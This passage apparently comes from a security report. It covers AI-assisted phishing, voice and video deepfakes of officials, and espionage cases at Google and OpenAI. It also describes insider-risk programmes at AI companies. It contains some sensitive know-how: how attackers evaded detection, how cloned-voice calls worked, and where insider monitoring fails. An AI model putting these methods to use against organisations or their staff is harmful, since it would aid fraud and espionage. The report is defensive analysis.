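Criminals have automated only part of the work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fraud, probably run from Cambodia, in which an AI chatbot posing as a dating agency's receptionist greeted men who clicked on an advertisement. Automation and human staff then took over on the messaging app Telegram, where a "mentor" used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed the victims to pay. Judging by the scammers' messages, they may have been dealing with hundreds of targets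 at a time, but OpenAI could not verify this.

### Can people hear that a voice is cloned?

A *deepfake* is AI-made audio, images or video that imitates a real person. An attacker can clone a voice from a few samples taken from interviews, videos or voicemail, and a recording of someone's testimony at a public hearing is more than enough.

A cloned voice can sound like the right person and still sound artificial, so researchers test these two qualities separately. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) reports an experiment by Barrington and colleagues that tested both. Listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated about 60% of the time, not much better than a coin toss.

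How accurately people detect cloned voices varies a good deal with the software and the listener. According to *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026), a large share of earlier studies found accuracy between 60% and 80%. People do better in their native language, and training can help a little. An education in computing, which many people in AI have, doesn't help.

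In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), listeners heard 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls, some spoken by people and some by AI, and on average identified fewer than half correctly, which is worse than random guessing. They listened for hesitations, pauses and emotion, all of which current software can imitate, and they often mistook real human voices for AI.

A regulator who mistakes a real whistleblower's voice for a fake and hangs up loses a report that the office exists to receive. Listeners in the experiments had an advantage over a busy official on a real call, because they knew that some voices were fake, but they couldn't ask the speaker questions, which was a disadvantage.

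### The impersonations of Susie Wiles and Marco Rubio

In May 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that someone was impersonating Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, in texts and calls to senators, governors and business executives. Some of those who took a call heard a voice that sounded like hers, and government officials thought the impersonator had used AI. Wiles told associates that someone had got into the contacts on her phone, which would explain how the caller had the right numbers.

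The caller asked one member of Congress for a list of people President Trump might pardon, and asked someone else for a cash transfer. Nobody has publicly reported sending money. Some recipients grew suspicious when the caller asked questions about Trump that the real Wiles could have answered herself.

A month later someone impersonated Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, in the same way. The *Washington Post* obtained a State Department cable of 3 July 2025 describing the case. The impersonator had opened an account on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with the display name "Marco.Rubio@state.gov". It looked like an official address, but Signal lets users choose any display name. The impersonator contacted at least five people: three foreign ministers, an American governor and a member of Congress. At least two of them got voice messages, and one got a text inviting them to talk on Signal.

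The department believed the aim was to get information or access to accounts. An American official told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed and were not very sophisticated.

The FBI had warned of such calls two weeks before the Wiles case became public. According to Avatier's summary in *Deepfake voice*, the FBI said attackers were sending texts and AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior American officials to build rapport before getting into the recipients' personal accounts. In December 2025 the FBI added that the impersonations went back to 2023 and that the impersonators had asked for money transfers, copies of personal documents and a code that would let them copy the target's contact list. They can use each copied list to find new targets, much as Star Blizzard used the mailboxes it broke into.

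The Wiles and Rubio cases targeted officials comparable to overseers. Governors and members of Congress make AI law, but the public accounts don't connect either case with AI policy. The cases are poor evidence that voice cloning succeeds, since most of the known recipients recognized the deception. But as with TA419's emails, we hear mainly from people who noticed.

The technique has since spread well beyond senior officials. *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data* (Markovic, 2026) reports an FBI warning about fraudsters who exploited the 2026 midterm elections. This is an ordinary criminal use of the technique by people with no obvious interest in policy.

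### Faked video calls

The best-known video deception of a policymaker came in September 2024. Ben Cardin, then chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, joined a video call with someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, until recently Ukraine's foreign minister. The caller pressed him on whether he supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. Cardin, who had met the real Kuleba, thought this was out of character and ended the call. The State Department then confirmed that the caller was not Kuleba.

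Companies have fared worse. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which the finance chief and other colleagues were all fakes. Kapko (2026) reports in *Authorities accuse trio of using AI deepfakes to defraud $129M from businesses* that in November 2026 the authorities accused three men of posing as chief executives and lawyers to get accounting staff to send large wire transfers. These are allegations, but the choice of targets makes sense because accounting staff are used to taking payment instructions from a chief executive with whom they may never have had a real conversation.

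Cardin's caller had the harder task of talking convincingly about policy with someone who knew both the subject and the man being impersonated. Anyone faking a call to a senior regulator would face the same problem. A fake call from that regulator to a junior colleague would be more like the frauds against companies, since the colleague might send a confidential risk assessment without asking many questions. That attack is plausible, but nobody has published a case.

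Making such a call no longer takes much skill. OpenAI banned accounts belonging to an operation it named "Silver Lining Playbook", which was probably run from China. One user had asked ChatGPT for simple instructions for installing face-swapping software for live video, claiming to be a novice at programming. Fake applicants for remote jobs could also use this software.

### What attackers have done with AI so far

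The Silver Lining accounts also targeted people fairly close to AI oversight. They used ChatGPT to draft emails to state-level American officials and to policy analysts in business and finance, offering paid consultations on how to interpret policy. They told the model to cite each recipient's public-sector background as proof that they were a perfect fit, and in one case uploaded screenshots of a person's LinkedIn profile. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone replied and couldn't tell whether the emails were sent.

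OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes an earlier group that did send phishing emails. Its accounts, since banned, overlapped with known hacking groups, and their activity fitted the interests of Chinese intelligence. The targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American universities and think tanks. The users had ChatGPT draft short, polite emails in English, Chinese and Japanese from supposed academics or conference organisers, then asked for changes of tone or regional wording. This gave them fluency and speed, but some drafts still had implausible contact details in the signature that nobody had corrected.

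OpenAI concluded that its model had given them no new offensive capability. Its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found more generally that attackers were adding AI to their old methods "rather than building new workflows around AI". OpenAI has some interest in saying this about its own product, but other evidence from the period is consistent with it. Hoxhunt, which has reason to emphasise the threat, attributed fewer than 5% of the malicious emails it analysed from 2024 to AI. TA419's fake sign-in page came from a tool that anyone can download.

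By 2026 at least one espionage group was also using AI to help run a phishing operation. The Pioneer's *Anthropic foils AI misuse for cyber, bio threats* (2026) reports that a group with links to the Russian state used AI to choose and register web addresses, set up the servers, send the phishing emails and watch for successful break-ins. The operation was one of those that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 and described in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that the group had targeted or was planning to target, including ministries, embassies and think tanks.

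ThePrint adds that the group's methods were consistent with those of Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for APT29. Google linked APT29, with low confidence, to the deception of Keir Giles. If both attributions are right, the group that spent weeks writing to one British expert in 2025 was automating much of its phishing a year later. Both attributions are uncertain, however, and Anthropic says it chose its cases because they were notable and new, not because they were typical.

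In a broader sample, interest in phishing seems to be falling. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, summarises Anthropic's study of 832 accounts the company had banned for malicious cyber activity. About two thirds had used AI to write malware, while the use of AI for phishing emails fell by 8.6%. The law firm takes this to mean that attackers have moved to more valuable uses of AI.

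They may have, but Anthropic can count only the accounts it catches. Malware is easier to recognize than a request for a polite invitation to a policy conference, which looks ordinary even when an attacker makes it. Attackers can also run an open model on their own computers, as Czybik's team did, so that no AI company sees their requests.

### When one victim is enough

An attacker who wants to get into an office may not care whose account they use. If they email 30 staff and each independently has a 5% chance of falling for it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%.

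The 5% is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. A rate of 1% gives 26%, and 10% gives 96%. The calculation also assumes that the 30 outcomes are independent, but in a real office, when one person makes a mistake, a colleague is often more likely to make the same one.

Suppose everyone gets the same email about a meeting, and there is an even chance that the meeting has already been cancelled. Nobody believes the email if it has, but otherwise each person has a 10% chance of falling for it. Each person's overall chance is still 5%, but the chance of at least one victim drops from 79% to 48%. When the attack does work, it fools about three people on average instead of two.

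One recipient's response also changes the odds for the others. If someone asks around, as Alex Engler did, later recipients will be on their guard. If someone signs in instead, the attacker can write to the other 29 from a colleague's real account, and the 5% figure is then far too low.

An average also hides differences between people. If three of the 30 each have a 50% chance of falling for the email and the rest never would, the average is again 5%, but the chance of at least one victim is 87.5%. A patient attacker can find such people by trying again with a different story, and has little reason to stop when each email costs three cents.

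The click rates from Braunschweig suggest that AI would make the most difference when an attacker can succeed through any one of many people. With 30 possible targets, a generic email with a 4% click rate has a 71% chance of at least one click, and an AI-written personal email with a 10% rate has a 96% chance, again assuming that clicks are independent. If the attacker needs one particular person, such as the auditor who must sign a report, the chances are only 4% and 10%. Seven minutes of a skilled person's time raised the rate to 24%, and a serious attacker would spend that long on such a target. Newer models may already write as well as the phishing researcher did, which would make that human work unnecessary.

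## Documented spying on AI companies

Apart from phishing, the known cases of spying on AI companies follow five routes: an employee copies documents, an employee records colleagues, an applicant uses a false identity, an outsider approaches or follows staff, or a hacker breaks into internal systems. The victims were AI companies or their suppliers, not specifically the people who oversee them. It is uncertain whether a foreign government was involved in either of the two best-documented cases, at Google and OpenAI.

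### The engineer who copied Google's designs

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer working on its supercomputing data centres. From the spring of 2022 he copied text from internal documents into the notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. Each step looks like ordinary office work, and because he copied the text and not the original files, software that scans for known confidential files would have had less to detect. According to the March 2024 indictment, the method helped him avoid immediate detection.

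The former Google engineer transferred 1,255 documents, totaling about 14,000 pages, in about a year, according to the government. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* gives a smaller figure, more than 2,000 pages, probably because it counts only the pages that contained trade secrets. The secrets concerned the machines that train AI models, not the models themselves. They described the chips Google designs for AI, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

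Ding was meanwhile preparing to leave. Around June 2022 he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and by early 2023 he was setting up his own company in China, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. MiraclePlus, a Beijing venture capital firm, gave Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake, as Prokerala's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reports. In late 2023 he applied to a government "talent plan" in Shanghai, writing that he would help China achieve "computing power infrastructure capabilities that are on par with the international level".

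Google caught Ding late, and partly by luck. According to the indictment, the company noticed in early December 2023 that he had uploaded more files, this time from China. Ding told Google's investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential material. He didn't mention the thousands of pages he already had. He resigned on 26 December. Google searched its older records only after learning, days later, that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It then found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. According to the indictment, a colleague had also been scanning Ding's badge at an American office, so that he seemed to be at work there while he was in China.

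At the trial in January 2026, the defence said the notes were personal reminders of Ding's work and that, like many Silicon Valley founders, he had only planned a company while still working for someone else. According to The Wire China, prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the secrets to anyone. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported that the jury deliberated for three hours. On 29 January it found him guilty on all 14 counts, seven of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage.

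### Why the judge overturned the espionage convictions

Both offences require a trade secret. For economic espionage, prosecutors must also prove that the accused intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or an organisation or agent that serves one. They don't have to prove that the government ordered it. Before the trial, Ding's lawyers argued that the charge could not apply because no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft, but the court refused to dismiss it, Courthouse News reported. The prosecution still failed to prove economic espionage.

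Its main problem was timing. Prosecutors had charged Ding with thefts between May 2022 and April 2023, but their best evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from the following autumn. Judge Vince Chhabria said it was very hard to conclude that Ding had that intent in April "based on what he did in September or October". Prosecutors replied that he had planned from the beginning to make his company succeed by partnering with the Chinese government. They also cited his download of the files from the cloud to his own computer in December 2023. Chhabria answered that they had never presented the download to the jury as a theft.

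In June the judge refused Ding a new trial and put off ruling on intent, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August he acquitted Ding of economic espionage but left the trade-secret convictions in place. The judge ruled that the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give secrets to anyone in it.

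Chhabria had to decide whether a rational jury could find, beyond a reasonable doubt, what one man intended in particular months. The ruling does not establish that China had no role. Proofpoint's attribution of the TA419 phishing emails to a China-aligned group is a claim about who probably ran a set of servers. That claim needs much less proof, and few public attributions of spying would meet the criminal standard.

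A government can also benefit from a theft it did not arrange. The U.S. Department of Justice said in its 2025 charges that Chinese talent programmes offer salaries, research funds and laboratory space to people who bring knowledge from abroad. Such an offer can tempt an engineer to steal before any official has contacted them. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out that prosecutors usually prove intent to benefit a state through messages, payments or a documented relationship. When an engineer acts on a public offer, such evidence may not exist.

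Incompetence can help the defence, because someone with no clear plan leaves little evidence of whom he meant to benefit. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Adams and Brown (2026) comment in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine the proof that he meant to help a foreign government.

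On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Each trade-secret count carried up to ten years. The Justice Department has appealed to have the espionage convictions reinstated, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding has appealed his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

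On 19 October, before the appeals were decided, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related investment entities. It said that Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in the theft or benefited from it, an accusation that doesn't depend on the Chinese state's involvement. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions egregious and said the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

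Accounts of the case written before August are now misleading. For example, the Justice Department's January press release quotes an FBI official saying that Ding stole "on behalf of China's government", the part the judge later found unproven.

### The recorder in OpenAI's meeting room

On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at OpenAI. The company dismissed him, according to SecurityWeek's *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026) cites Alfozan's LinkedIn profile, which shows that he joined OpenAI in 2025 and had earlier worked at Meta.

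The Justice Department announced the arrest on 13 October. It alleges that Alfozan hid an audio recorder behind a television in a room where OpenAI's executives meet, and that he had searched for information about rooms and calendars. The searches, if he made them, would fit a plan to record particular meetings, since they could show him who would be in the room and when. He is presumed innocent, and the allegations have not been tested at trial.

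Prosecutors have charged him with one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. To convict him, they must prove that he deliberately recorded other people's private conversations or tried to, but not that he served a foreign state. The espionage case against Ding failed on that last point.

As of early December 2026, prosecutors had not charged Alfozan with acting under foreign direction. The complaint doesn't allege spying, as Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) notes, though the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, implied that the case concerned national security. In an October filing, prosecutors said that Alfozan was in frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried several times to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. They wrote that he may have wanted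 to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both, and that more serious charges might follow.

Such contacts could fit either espionage or an ordinary job offer. Saudi Arabia is investing heavily in AI, and a Saudi engineer at OpenAI is an obvious person to recruit. Prosecutors raised the contacts to persuade a judge that Alfozan might flee, and powerful contacts abroad would support that argument whatever he discussed with them.

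On 19 October, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused to release Alfozan. He had offered to secure a bond with his own assets and the support of the Saudi consulate, according to EconoTimes' *Judge Denies Former OpenAI Engineer Bail Despite $1 Million Asset Pledge* (2026). Prosecutors cited his travel plans and his family's departure after his arrest.

Alfozan's lawyer, David Rizk, asked again for his release in November. Rizk wrote in his motion that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting. Prosecutors replied that Alfozan was assuming "without support, that the government's investigation is complete", and that he still had considerable resources and ties to Saudi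 Arabia. On 24 November Tse allowed his release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor.

About six weeks of investigation without new evidence makes the foreign-agent theory somewhat less likely, but doesn't rule it out. The fact that the investigation is unfinished isn't evidence for or against the theory. Tse was deciding only whether Alfozan would return to court, so neither of his rulings is much evidence of whether Alfozan placed the recorder or why.

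### False applicants, followed staff and break-ins

Anthropic's 2026 securities filing describes job applicants with false identities. Companies list risks in such filings partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the mention is poor evidence of how often this happens. American court cases show more clearly how the fraud works. Someone abroad, often a North Korean, uses a stolen American identity to get a remote job. The employer sends a laptop to what it believes is the new employee's home. An accomplice there keeps it switched on while the worker controls it from abroad, so every login seems to come from the United States.

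In July 2025 a judge sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean workers get jobs at 309 American companies and earn more than $17 million. Most of these workers seem to want wages, which help their government get round sanctions, but the jobs also give them access to company systems. In June 2025 the Justice Department described a scheme of this kind in which someone had opened export-controlled files at a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

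Nobody has published a case of a false applicant at an organisation that evaluates AI models. Such a case is plausible because a small evaluator may hire technical staff remotely and give them access to unreleased models within weeks. A government regulator is probably harder to infiltrate this way because it usually checks identities more thoroughly.

Outsiders can also watch a company's staff without working there. Prosecutors have charged a Russian with stalking staff of Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis and AI software to governments and armed forces. Someone who follows an employee can learn where they live, when they travel and who they meet, and may frighten them. The charge does not establish that the accused is guilty, and their nationality alone is not evidence that the Russian government was behind any stalking.

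The *New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and copied details of its AI designs from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and noted that no information about customers or partners had been stolen.

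That explanation may well be right, but no outsider could check it for over a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the safety of future AI systems at OpenAI, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later dismissed him for leaking information. He said the dismissal was politically motivated, which the company denied.

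A similar break-in today might still stay secret. California's incident-reporting rule covers unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) if it leads to death or injury, but that would not include the theft of a forum discussion.

In February 2022, a group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and stole staff passwords and company data. It threatened to publish the data unless Nvidia removed a restriction that made some of its graphics cards worse at mining cryptocurrency. In 2023 a London jury found that British teenagers had taken part. The attackers used stolen information to try to change a company's decision, though that decision had nothing to do with AI policy. More recently, Taiwanese prosecutors detained an Nvidia employee in an investigation into chip smuggling, according to The Next Web. Smugglers want the chips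 themselves, so this case is better evidence of what insiders can do for an outside buyer than of spying.

| Route | Case | What the person took or sought | Legal position | Role of a foreign state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee who takes documents | Linwei Ding, Google | Designs for AI supercomputers | Trade-secret convictions stand; both sides have appealed | Unproven, the judge found |
| Employee who records others | Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI | Allegedly, executives' conversations | One interception charge | Not charged |
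| Applicant with a false identity | North Korean remote workers | Mostly wages, sometimes files | Convictions, including an accomplice's | North Korea, according to the American government |
| Outsider who follows staff | Palantir | Unclear | Stalking charge | Not established |
| Break-in | OpenAI, 2023 | Discussions of AI designs | No known prosecution | None, OpenAI believed |
| Break-in | Nvidia, 2022 | Passwords and company data, to force a change to a product | A jury found that teenagers took part | None known |

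### What the cases mean for overseers

Most of the people in these cases wanted technology or money. No one is known to have searched a company's systems for its safety test results or its plans for dealing with a regulator. The clearest sign of interest in AI policy is still the emails TA419 sent to experts outside the companies. So far, spies seem to look for technology inside companies and for information about policy outside them, but there are too few cases to be sure.

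A recorder in an executive meeting room could capture discussions about whether to release a model that did badly in a safety test, what to tell a regulator, or how to answer a director's objections. Meeting minutes contain what people agreed to write down, but a recording also captures who hesitated, who gave way and which argument persuaded them.

An attacker could use this for most of the aims in the table of overseers above. Someone who heard a safety manager argue against a release would know before other outsiders that the decision was in doubt. They could then send the manager a forged research result supporting the objection, or look for something embarrassing to use against them. They might also hear that a colleague felt ignored and might welcome a sympathetic stranger. None of this has been reported in the Alfozan case, and the public allegations don't establish what, if anything,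 the device recorded.

Passwords, passkeys and encryption can't protect a spoken conversation from a recorder in the room. The same is true in the meeting rooms of regulators and think tanks. These are plausible targets, and most of them let visitors in.

Stealing documents from an overseer would often be easier than it was from Google. Ding moved thousands of pages over about a year, which gave the company many chances to notice. A state agency's copy of a risk summary is probably far shorter, and an employee could photograph it with a phone in a few minutes without sending anything over the network.

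The information also loses its value sooner. A chip design can be useful for years, so Google still had something to protect when it discovered the uploads about nineteen months after they began. Advance word that a regulator will order changes to a model is very valuable, but only for the few days before the announcement. Even a successful investigation would come too late to prevent the harm, although the threat of prison might deter others.

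Such a case might also be harder to prosecute. American trade-secret law protects information that has economic value because it is secret. A developer's unpublished test results would probably qualify, but an adviser's note that one official is still undecided might not. Economic espionage charges also require a trade secret. Other laws protect government records, forbid hacking, and restrict the interception of conversations on any subject. The law probably gives the least protection to a document that an employee of a think tank or evaluator was allowed to read and then passed on.

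### The cases nobody detected

The known cases probably make spies look clumsier than they are. Google found Ding's earlier uploads after he made new ones and after it learned about his appearance in Beijing, so he might have escaped notice if he had stopped in April 2023. The public learned of the OpenAI forum break-in because people told a newspaper. A careful spy who takes what they need once, keeps the same job and never boasts to investors would leave far fewer clues.

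The record can also mislead about which methods are common, because some are easier to detect than others. Companies log file transfers but rarely search for hidden recording devices. Suppose, for illustration, that they detect half of the employees who copy documents and only 5% of those who record meetings. If there were 20 of each, companies would find about ten who copied documents and one who recorded a meeting, so copying would appear ten times as common. Nobody knows the true detection rates.

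Investigators also find more spies among the people they watch most closely. In 2022 the Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme of prosecutions for economic espionage and related offences, after critics accused it of treating people with Chinese ties as suspects. Some of the thefts it prosecuted were real. But if companies and prosecutors watch Chinese employees more closely than others, the number of Chinese defendants is a poor measure of China's share of the spying. Spying by rival American companies is then also more likely to go unnoticed.

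The public record may also exaggerate foreign governments' involvement while missing many thefts, because an arrest for suspected spying gets more attention than a later finding that nobody proved a state's role. Ding's case, for example, would have counted as confirmed economic espionage in any list made in the spring of 2026, but would no longer have counted by the autumn.

The lack of published cases involving overseers is weaker evidence that none occurred if such cases are unlikely to be noticed and reported. If an insider had secretly passed on an overseer's confidential information ten times, and each case had a 50% chance of coming to light, the chance that all ten stayed hidden would be 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. The lack of published cases would then be strong evidence that this had not happened. But if each case had only a 5% chance of coming to light, the chance that all ten stayed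 hidden would be 0.95^10, or about 60%.

Large AI companies may be closer to the first figure, at least for bulk copying, because they have security teams that examine employees' activity. Small evaluators, think tanks and new state offices are probably closer to the second, because they have fewer people to review records and may not keep them at all. A dinner conversation in which an official describes a draft decision leaves no record.

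## How insider-risk programmes work at AI companies

An insider-risk programme is an organisation's ongoing effort to prevent harm by insiders, deliberate or not, and to limit the damage when prevention fails. A good programme protects internal safety researchers from outsiders who want to use them, but its investigators also monitor them.

American federal agencies that hold classified information have had to run insider-risk programmes since 2011. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) explains the 26 minimum standards they must meet. Contractors that handle classified information have a similar duty, but it doesn't cover an AI company's ordinary research. AI companies therefore largely choose how much of the government model to adopt.

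The *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021), from Carnegie Mellon University, recommends 22 practices. It draws on more than 3,000 incidents in which a court convicted someone or found them liable, so these incidents exclude insiders who were never caught or whose employers dismissed them quietly.

The best-known advice for AI companies comes from RAND, an American research organisation. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) describes five levels of security. Level 3 should stop criminal hacking groups and insiders.

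### Vetting, access and separate rooms

Before hiring, an employer confirms applicants' identities and looks for undisclosed ties or debts that someone could exploit. RAND's Level 3 includes a background check for every employee. Anthropic told the *Financial Times* that it vets its staff strictly (Constantin, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, 2026).

Checks before hiring can't detect someone who decides to misuse their access years later. In 2013 the predecessor of Britain's National Protective Security Authority, which advises organisations on protecting their staff and premises, published a study of more than 120 insider cases. In about three quarters of them, the insider had decided on their own to misuse their access, and only about 6% of the insiders had joined the organisation for that purpose. Linwei Ding had worked at Google for about three years before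 he began copying its designs. RAND therefore recommends extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to model weights or other sensitive systems.

Some security chiefs recommend going further by investigating employees' social ties and finances, and even using lie detectors, according to *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. American federal law bars most private employers from screening staff with lie detectors, and the machines' poor accuracy is a good reason for the ban.

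Once hired, staff should get only the access their work requires. At RAND's Level 3, for example, no more than 20 people can copy the weights, and no more than 50 can work on them directly, on an isolated network. At most 100 people can use another route, which lets them run their own programs on the weights but limits how much data comes out. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code.

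OpenAI's employees had complained for years that its security was lax, according to a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Five people familiar with the company's practices said that it kept most of its code in one shared repository, where anyone with access could read about sensitive projects unrelated to their jobs. OpenAI replied that it holds much of its most sensitive work elsewhere under strict controls, and that the repository doesn't contain its model weights.

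The size and complexity of a company's file store once gave it some protection, but AI agents can now search it. Prosecutors say Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of hiding a recorder at OpenAI, used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. An AI assistant that can read every file in a company gives all its users the same access, unless the company limits it to files that each user could already open.

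DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) reported in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* that researchers called for tighter limits on employees' access after Alfozan's arrest. Such limits would hinder searches of this kind, but only a physical search will find a recorder behind a television. RAND recommends monthly sweeps for unauthorised devices in its advice on data centres, but executives rarely meet there.

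Separating rooms and projects limits how much any one person can give away, including a loyal person who has been deceived. Constantin reports that OpenAI walls off parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles. Meta houses its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

RAND's later report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), treats separation as the main defence for research ideas, which a person can pass on in a short conversation. It proposes that each sensitive area of research have its own list of authorised people, confidentiality agreement and code name that reveals nothing. This can hinder safety work, because a safety researcher may need to see several projects to judge one risk. If a project's managers control the list, they can also exclude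 a critic and give security as the reason.

Outsiders know about many of these measures only from unnamed sources. The *Financial Times* based its account on information from a person familiar with each company's plans.

| Company | Measure | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tented spaces, turnstiles, zoned meeting rooms; recruits from the CIA | The *Financial Times* |
| OpenAI | Separate, restricted stores for much of its most sensitive work | OpenAI |
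| OpenAI | A quarter of production engineers moved to security work in August 2026 | One unnamed person, to Reuters |
| Anthropic | Strict vetting, access controls, insider-risk monitoring | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Recruits from American intelligence for "internal risk" roles | The *Financial Times* |
| Meta | A restricted building for its Superintelligence Lab | The *Financial Times* |

The companies' own statements are the vaguest source of information on these programmes. Any company can say its vetting is strict, and outsiders have no way to compare vetting across companies.

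### Why most alerts are false

Monitoring software tracks each person's normal activity, such as which files they open and when, and raises an alert when they depart from it. Other software looks for confidential data leaving the company. An unusual download could mean theft or a stolen account, but it could also mean somebody has started a new project.

Even accurate software produces mostly false alerts, because malicious employees are rare. Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, of whom 5 are malicious, and its software flags 90% of the malicious staff and 1% of everyone else:

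- **True alerts:** 5 × 0.90 = 4.5
- **False alerts:** 4,995 × 0.01 ≈ 50
- **Share of alerts that are right:** 4.5 ÷ 54.5 ≈ 8%, or about one in twelve

These figures are invented, and nobody knows how many malicious staff any AI company has. If there were one malicious employee instead of five, only about one alert in 57 would identify that person. If the software flagged 1% of innocent staff every month, the company would have about 600 false alerts a year to investigate.

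An alert is therefore a reason to investigate further, but very weak evidence of guilt. Suppose human reviewers clear nine in ten of the innocent people flagged and one in ten of the malicious ones. About five innocent and four malicious people would remain under suspicion. The review would have greatly improved the odds, but a company that fired everyone left on the list would still fire more innocent people than malicious ones.

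Reviewers need more than computer logs. For example, human resources may know that an employee changed teams last week, which would explain why they opened unfamiliar files. The National Insider Threat Task Force advises agencies to involve human resources, security and counterintelligence staff in designing a programme, along with lawyers and officials responsible for privacy and whistleblower protection.

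OpenAI has advertised for a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience and an American security clearance, according to 虎嗅网. The job pays a base salary of $230,400 to $500,000 and involves working with human resources, lawyers and sometimes the police. In early 2024 OpenAI asked for only three years' experience for a similar job. The company's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI before joining in August 2025.

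Anthropic and OpenAI are both recruiting insider-risk staff quickly. Revelio Labs, a company that analyses job data, counted 33 such recruitments at Anthropic in 2026, up from 14 the year before, and 22 at OpenAI, up from 9. The increases show that the companies take the problem more seriously than they did, but they don't measure how well the new investigators can distinguish a spy from an employee who has started a new project.

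Colleagues can notice changes in behaviour that leave no trace on a computer. RAND cites an American defence department study of employees convicted of taking data, which found that people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases. That is a good reason to give staff an easy way to report concerns, but hindsight may inflate the figure, because people search their memories for oddities after an arrest. The figure also leaves out innocent colleagues who behaved just as oddly.

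### Support during employment and procedures at the end

People in debt, under threat or in a bitter dispute with a manager are easier to recruit. The guide by Gardner and colleagues therefore includes practices that have little to do with surveillance, such as organising work to reduce stress and dealing with conflict early. It reports that insiders misbehave less where staff feel the organisation supports them. This is a correlation, and it may arise because resentful people both misbehave more and rate their employer lower. Still, support costs little compared with an investigation and is worth giving even if it prevents few thefts.

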